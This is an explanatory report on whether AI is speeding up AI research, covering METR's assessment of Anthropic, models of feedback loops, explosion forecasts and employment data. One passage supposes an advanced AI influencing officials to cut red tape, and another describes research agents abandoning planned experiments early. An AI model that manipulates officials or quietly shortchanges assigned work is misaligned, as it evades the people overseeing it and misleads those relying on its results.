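Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its AI, Claude, writes more than 80% of the company's newly merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

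Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds when its staff give it programming work. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. That success rate saves a great deal of labour if a person can spot a failure in minutes, but much less if finding it takes as long as doing the task.

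METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that tested how much AI helps people instead of asking them. METR, an evaluation group, randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups used AI, so the gain over working without it could be larger, but the pilot covered only one task.

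Most of this evidence comes from work with a clear score or an obvious finishing point, and much research has neither. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. It rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, and on the original tasks that time had doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR had the models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

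*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of open-ended research. The team took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

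The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the researchers rejected both papers the agents wrote, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but chose the first after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

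The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all of the same failures, so the cause was not one badly built agent. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Fable 5, which appeared in METR's pilot. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

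Anthropic's reply to this objection is that most AI research does not require major new ideas. It says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The company also reports an experiment in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

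The tasks left to people limit the speed-up, so the importance of human judgement depends on its share of the work. If choosing directions took up 5% of a researcher's time, the limit would be 20 times, but it would fall to about 3.3 times if the share were 30%. Much of Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its suggestion that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. A laboratory might make up for poor judgement by trying many more ideas, but only if it has the compute to test them.

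### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success on separate tasks does not show that a laboratory as a whole is moving faster. In the second half of 2026 Anthropic let METR look for such a speed-up in its internal records, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

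Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly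 slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper. The public numbers are therefore much better evidence that progress has sped up than that its pace has doubled.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Employees disagreed about the cause: one told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures across the field, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a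 problem at length before answering.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check that finding, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. It also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR regrets that readers have to rely so much on its judgement.

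METR's assessment still has some value, though secrecy makes it less persuasive. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast. But the record does not suggest that it was boasting. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version of the same document, Brinsa writes, gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even a reader who gives METR's private evidence no weight should believe in some acceleration, and one who trusts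 METR's judgement has reason to put it near 2.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

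In Cotra's calculation, capability depends on software quality multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add up. Suppose software and compute had each been adding 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. To double that to 4 while compute still adds 1, software has to add 3, three times its old rate. If software had been adding two-thirds of the total, it would need 2.5 times its old rate. She gives 2.5 to 3 as the likely range but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

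Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so a is 0.5 in the model above. Speeding up software progress by a factor of 2 to 3 then takes the square of that factor in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the laboratory needs ever more labour to stay at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the gain in labour may have reached about tenfold, but she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring nine colleagues for every researcher would achieve less, because teams lose time coordinating.

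The squaring step depends on the value of a. If a were one-third, the speed-up would have to be cubed instead, and the laboratory would need 8 to 27 times the labour. Someone who believes that compute matters most must therefore either accept that AI has an even bigger effect on labour or doubt that AI labour caused most of the speed-up.

Kwa (2026), in a METR note from July, estimated the same quantity by starting instead from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The overall gain stays between 2.7 and 3 times whether code substitutes well or badly for other work. If it substitutes badly, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have made each remaining hour of coding more than 20 times as productive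 to yield eight times the code. If it substitutes well, they would have moved time towards coding, and making each hour about five times as productive would be enough.

The estimate falls if the new code is wordier or less useful than the old. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. A correction of that size lowers the gain to about 2 times. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

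Kwa's figure is a quarter of Cotra's, although the two are only four months apart. Anthropic was using better models by November, and he counted only help with coding, which may explain the gap. But part of the speed-up may have come from something other than AI labour, in which case Cotra attributed too much of it to AI.

Cotra sees some support in reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. Those figures came from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Survey results also vary widely. In one survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's researchers gave a median of 4 times for their output in March. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR study in which developers believed AI had made them about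 20% faster when it had actually slowed them by about 20%. The match between 10 and 12 therefore adds little to Cotra's argument.

### Compute for experiments

An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a long training run. If all of a laboratory's researchers are waiting for chips, making them faster gains nothing. The model above understates this problem, because its form always lets extra labour make up for missing compute. Suppose instead that the amount of research done is

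1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K),

with L and K both starting at 1. Ten times the labour on the same compute then produces about 1.8 times as much research. A hundred times the labour produces 1.98 times as much, and no amount of labour can double it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that Anthropic has already sped up roughly twofold from added labour without hitting this limit. He thinks this rules out the strong version of the bottleneck argument that he has seen economists endorse. The speed-up would count heavily against the equation just given, since by Cotra's reasoning software progress is now two to three times as fast as before.

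But Davidson's reply works only if the gain came from labour rather than compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Counting the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

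METR's confidence that compute did not cause the acceleration does not rebut him, because it is about the compute used to train models, and he means the compute used to try out ideas. If he is right, AI may still have caused the whole acceleration by making extra compute worth buying. But the past year would then be weak evidence about a loop running on a fixed stock of chips, which is the case that matters most for an explosion.

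Davidson himself thinks compute may become a bottleneck later. Some improvements might also appear only in very large training runs, which would tie software progress to hardware growth. He considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

The stock of chips is still growing. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's exponents multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. While that growth continues, a shortage of compute would slow the loop but not stop it, and the pace would depend increasingly on how quickly other industries can supply chips and electricity.

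### Diminishing returns

In most fields, researchers have to work harder and harder for the same rate of improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes this as the normal condition of research, because problems get more difficult, and its model represents the effect with the exponent b. If compute stays fixed and a and b are both 0.5, a laboratory has to double its labour each time its software doubles in quality to keep improving at the same rate. If b is 1 instead, it has to quadruple its labour.

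The past year's results are compatible with a high value of b. Suppose AI multiplies a laboratory's labour by ten once and then improves no further as a researcher. With a and b at 0.5 and compute fixed, progress at first runs about 3.2 times as fast as before. It then slows as the easy improvements run out, returning to its original pace once the software is ten times better. Early on, this burst would look just like the start of an explosion. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but one year of faster progress is too short to show how quickly they set in.

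Davidson divides the loop into three stages: a better model adds labour, labour adds to the total research effort, and effort produces a better model. He argues that if progress has become faster, at least one of those stages must be stronger than people thought. Someone who doubts that AI is doing much of the research therefore needs another explanation for the acceleration, such as that AI has become easier to improve. Davidson thinks this is partly true, because of gains from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

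A sceptic can accept this and still doubt the explosion. A new training method may open up a supply of easy improvements that later runs out, much as a new mine raises output for a while without changing how quickly mines empty. In the model, that would be a temporary rise in c with no change in b. Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

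### How long the loop would run

A laboratory can use a lot of AI without starting a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement. Today's research agents mostly improve products, for instance by making training cheaper, but don't make the research process more efficient. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes newer systems that try to improve the research process itself. They show promise in coding, but nobody yet knows how well they work on frontier AI research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also treats AI's growing role in research as insufficient evidence of sustained self-improvement.

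METR's findings fit that caution. In October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. But the feedback argument doesn't require AI to work alone. If each new model helps people build the next one faster, the feedback loop is already running with people in it. The work people still do limits the loop's speed, so the loop can run faster each time AI takes over more of that work.

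The speed of the loop also depends on how long each round takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with three quantities: how much each improvement adds to research ability, how quickly further improvement gets harder, and the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. The delay can matter as much as the size of each improvement. If every round multiplies research ability by 1.5, ability grows about fivefold in two years when a round takes six months, but only by half when a round takes two years. A laboratory shortens the delay when it gives a new model to its own researchers months before releasing it to the public.

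Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, have projected. The extrapolation is indeed naive, because it assumes that the next rounds will resemble the last one, even though compute, human judgement or diminishing returns might each start to limit progress. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. But growth that is going to level off can look exponential until shortly before it does, and research judgement, the ability most likely to limit the acceleration, is among the hardest to measure.

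The loop could have a large effect even if it stopped early. If software quality doubled only six times before progress stalled, a laboratory would get 64 times as much from the same training compute. Training compute currently triples every year, so its growth alone would take almost four years to produce the same gain. If the six doublings came within a single year, people building defences on the old schedule would have nearly three fewer years than they had planned for.

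## Whether the world outside the laboratories would slow the effects

If the feedback loop does run and a laboratory gets 64 times as much from its training compute within a year, hospitals, factories and ministries would not change immediately. How quickly they would change after that is a separate dispute, and people who agree completely about the pace of AI research can give answers that differ by decades.

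### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They start from research effort, the total thinking that people and AI systems put into research. Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year. For AI, they multiply two trends from early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies of an equally good model each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

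This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the combined effort of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps well within one. From then on, total research effort would grow nearly as fast as AI research effort. They call the resulting surge in discovery a technology explosion.

To work out how much effort a century in a decade would take, they use a close relative of the equation for a laboratory's software:

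growth rate of A = c × S⁰·⁷⁵ × A⁻²·⁴,

where A is now the level of technology and S is research effort. The exponents are rough values that economists have used for the economy between 1930 and 2015. The first means that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 68%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The second means that doubling the level of technology cuts the pace by about four-fifths, because the easier ideas have gone. Making technology advance ten times as fast therefore takes an immediate jump to about 21.5 times the research effort. Staying at that pace takes growth in effort of 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The product is about 620.

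Even their conservative scenario easily exceeds that figure. In it, training runs have stopped growing and AI research sets off no feedback loop, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By the equation, that growth produces more progress in the decade than 300 years would at the present rate.

Research also needs equipment and experiments, and some experiments, such as drug trials, are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by assuming that thinking makes up 70% of research input, roughly labour's share of research spending, and that equipment does not grow at all. The effort required then rises from 620 times to about 7,400 times. They allow for 10,000, which still leaves a thousandfold margin.

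The margin is that wide only because the equation assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In a footnote that thanks the economist Phil Trammell, they try a formula in which researchers gradually run out of useful things to do while they wait for results, so the pace rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. With that allowance, they concede, "the case no longer seems clear". The forecast therefore depends far more on how well thinking can substitute for experiments than on how many AI researchers there will be.

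MacAskill and Moorhouse are hopeful that research could speed up even if experiments were scarce. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly, and a century's worth of average progress doesn't require every field to keep up. AI researchers could reanalyse old data and run simulations, and it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the best experiments. These points are persuasive for fields whose rules people know well enough to program. They are weaker for medicine, where much of the uncertainty is about what a drug does in a body that nobody can fully simulate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect a smaller speed-up in drug development.

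They don't find slow institutions reassuring either. If technology speeds up tenfold and people do not, they write, it is as if everyone had lived through the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In their compressed version of history, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later.

### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion to follow. Today, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI and dextrous robots could do nearly all skilled work, they could extract materials, make parts and build more factories, power plants and robots. Industry could then grow without waiting for workers.

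They offer two rough calculations of the speed. In the first, a $100,000 robot replaces a worker on $50,000 a year. It could work about five times the hours, doing $250,000 worth of work a year. With running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in less than six months. The second calculation starts from the time it takes to build power plants and high-tech factories, which is about one to three years. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were doing so at any time, their number would double about every two and a half years.

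The first calculation assumes a robot that can already do the job, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to an extremely drunk person. The second describes slower change than it seems to, because automated factories that began as a thousandth of world industry would need ten doublings, or 25 years, to equal its present size. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the doublings could become much shorter, and they point out that fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week. They also admit that factories, unlike fruit flies, need planning permission. Governments could slow construction by withholding permits, but a country that waived them might outgrow all the others, so a few such countries would be enough to keep industry growing quickly.

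### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. They predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades, because a better model changes nothing until people turn it into products, use the products and reorganise their work around them. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan gives each stage its own measurements and limits, roughly as follows:

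| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
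| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The stages also depend on one another. Developers of self-driving cars needed cars on the road to collect data, but could add more only as the cars became safer. Repeating this cycle took them decades.

AI can be widely used and still change little. Narayanan cites a finding from 2024 that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. A newer French survey shows a similar gap. Genre and Parpais (2026) report for the Banque de France that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI early in the year, but only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. They conclude that the main challenge now is less to adopt AI than to use it to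 improve how firms are organised and perform.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that self-improving AI would not get past these limits, because the limits lie outside the AI. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain. In a footnote they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

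Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues come close to refuting this. But the covert chatbot of Velez and colleagues had little effect, as the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would lead one to expect. Even if they are wrong about what AI can do, they may still be right that its abilities are slow to have effects.

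Their position on AI has also shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, but they add that people can change the bottlenecks. For example, they accept the sceptic's objection that AI won't soon cure nearly all diseases because clinical trials take years, but ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, perhaps by allowing more of it to be done on computers. Their forecast of slow change therefore depends on how quickly institutions reform, and they are campaigning for reform.

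### Weak links

Economists reach a similar conclusion by treating production as a chain of tasks in which the scarcest task holds back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. A simplified version of their formula, for ten equally important tasks, is

output = 1 / (0.1/x₁ + 0.1/x₂ + … + 0.1/x₁₀),

where each x is the amount of one task that gets done. Every x starts at 1, so output does too. If AI then takes over some of the tasks and does 10 or 1,000 times as much of them, output becomes:

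| Tasks AI takes over | AI does 10 times as much | AI does 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

The AI's power has little effect on output until it can do the last task, after which the effect is enormous. This result assumes that one task cannot stand in for another. If output were the average of the ten amounts, doing 1,000 times as much of a single task would raise it about 100 times. The table also assumes that everyone stays in their old job. If the people from the nine automated tasks could move to the tenth and do it equally well, output would rise about 92 times instead of 9.9.

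Aghion, Jones and Jones had already described both possibilities in 2019. In Jones and Tonetti's summary of that work, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti add estimates of the speed. They calculate that automation has driven most past growth. If American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the private business sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In a simulation where AI continues this historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes become infinite around 2060, so the model has to break down before then.

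These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic measurement". More importantly, both simulations base their pace on past automation, and the dispute is about whether that pace is about to change. According to a survey of the field in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Weak links are a good reason to think that AI must take over most tasks before output soars, but they don't show how soon that will happen.

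Both sides could also be right, because they are partly measuring different things. Economists are looking at incomes, while MacAskill and Moorhouse are looking at technology. When one industry becomes far more productive, its share of the economy can shrink, as farming's has. Mathematics and computing could therefore make a century's progress in a decade while economic growth looked fairly ordinary.

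### Whether AI could do the adapting itself

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group also produced AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress. The reply quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. The two had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do, such as commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had missed two-thirds of cases.

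The AI Futures Project answers that these are the most cautious users and the boldest ones will determine the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use began without a decision by any hospital or law firm, and some of it was against the rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor read such numbers differently. They point out in their guide that surveys of doctors' use of AI can include the transcription of dictated notes. In one survey, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Whichever reading is right, a doctor who privately consults a chatbot may give different advice but can prescribe only drugs that regulators have approved. Limits on how fast AI is adopted are much harder to ignore when the next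 step needs someone else's approval than when the choice is one person's alone.

The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that very few adopters are needed, since its scenario depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories face little regulation and are expert users, so they can start using a new model for research with almost no delay. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this. A sufficiently advanced system could then help with other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. It might also need less practice than earlier systems. Self-driving cars have taken decades, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the slow progress may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from data. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories.

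AI could do much of the work of adapting, such as drafting permit applications, redesigning production lines and training staff. The speed of change would then depend on the steps AI could not shorten, such as public consultations, votes and the months that doctors must follow patients in a trial. Governments can shorten some of these steps, and often do in a war or an emergency. Limits outside the laboratories should therefore delay most civilian uses, probably by years. They protect much less against an organisation that controls every step itself, as a laboratory or an army may.

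### What employment figures show so far

If AI were already changing the wider economy quickly, the effects should show up in employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, there are now 89 rather than 110, so employment is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. In the July 2025 data, the gap was 15%.

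Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing many more. The declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between occupations appeared before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously hit young people in automatable jobs hardest. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

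Findings from elsewhere are mixed. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because the period is short and firms' use of AI remains modest. The Treasury sees an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada finds that people in exposed occupations face a greater risk of unemployment, mainly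 because it has become harder for them to find work. That resembles the American pattern, but the Bank measures the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

Better data of this kind would still not settle the forecast, because they describe the effects of models that firms have already had time to adopt. Both camps can explain why total employment has barely moved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adaptation to take decades, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the explosion only once AI can replace human researchers. In the weak-link table, an economy with five of its ten tasks automated has only doubled its output, and we cannot tell from that figure how close the other five are to being automated. Employment is also ambiguous, since a firm whose workers become more productive may hire fewer people, or more if demand for its product grows enough. The figures are evidence against any claim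 that AI has already displaced workers on a large scale.

### How many other people an effect needs

The limits vary so much between activities that a single forecast for all of them is not very useful. It helps to ask, for each activity, how many other people have to cooperate before a capable system can have an effect.

A software attack needs almost nobody's cooperation, its target is already online, and it runs at computer speed, so a jump in hacking ability could have consequences within days. Persuasion needs people who will listen and chances to raise the subject. Biological research needs a working laboratory and time for organisms to grow. A contagious disease could then spread on its own, while a medicine would still need trials, regulators, manufacturers and willing patients.

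Manufacturing requires far more cooperation, from landowners, suppliers, power companies, planning authorities and customers. Government may require the most, because officials, courts and voters can each delay a change, and are often legally required to. Delays occurred even in the Covid pandemic, when everyone involved wanted to move fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a key American meeting on the emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the drug regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

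A step-change could therefore reach computer security years before it reached factories, even if a single model had the ability to transform both.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the gains from AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. His example is somebody using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the ten-task formula, doing a hundred times as much of one task raises output by 11%, while cutting one task to a hundredth of its level lowers output by 91%.

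Some harms still require many people to cooperate. Anyone who wants to seize and run a country needs soldiers, officials and engineers, at least until machines can replace them. Spare capacity can also keep one failure from stopping a whole system. But even in software, where both sides can work fastest, defenders depend on more people than attackers do. AI might write a fix for a security flaw in an hour, but every owner of an affected machine then has to install it, and an attacker needs only one machine without the fix.

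## How strong the evidence can get before the change arrives

A defence that needs many people's cooperation has to start early, so its builders must decide on incomplete evidence. Critics often reply that nobody has proved a step-change is coming. Depending on the critic, "proved" can mean that the claim is very probable, that the probability rests on a lot of evidence, or that the evidence would convince a doubter. A forecast about AI can meet one of these standards but not another.

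### Probability and weight

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and the weight of evidence is how much information that probability rests on. A sensible person gives a 50% chance of heads both to a new coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed and to an old one that has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of another head is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). After three more tosses of each coin, all heads, that chance is 80% for the new coin but only 50.1% for the old one, because the credence about the old coin rests on much more evidence.

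Forecasting advanced AI is more like forecasting the new coin. A forecaster may change their estimate a lot in a month without having been careless before.

A claim can also be probable when the evidence offered for it is poor. Early in 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the company's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if that evidence were all it had. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release.

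### One update, worked through

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a step-change is near, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the change is near as if it isn't. In 100 worlds like ours, the change would be near in 20. If the evidence appears in 80% of those 20 worlds and in 20% of the other 80, it appears in 16 worlds of each kind. The person should therefore raise their estimate to 50%.

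In odds, the calculation is

1:4 × 4 = 1:1.

Anyone who would count a result as evidence for a step-change has to lower their credence if it fails to appear. In the same table of worlds, the evidence is absent in 4 of the worlds where the step is near and 64 of the others, so its absence lowers the credence that the step is near to about 6%.

A sceptic who starts at 2% and sees the same evidence should move only to about 7.5%. Neither person has made a mistake, but one now thinks the step is as likely as not and the other still thinks it is very unlikely. To reach 50%, the sceptic would need evidence that is 49 times more likely if the step is near than if it is not. The sceptic may also dispute the factor of four, which is an estimate. Progress at a laboratory should speed up if a step-change is near, but a new training method could also speed it up once and then yield no further gains.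 Someone who thinks such one-off gains are common might use a factor of 1.5, which would raise a 20% credence only to 27%.

### What courts ask for

Courts require different levels of proof for different decisions. In the United States, a police officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts and not just a hunch. A claimant in a civil case must usually prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally avoid giving a number for this standard, but people who do often choose one above 90%. Raising a credence from 20% to 95% would take evidence that is 76 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

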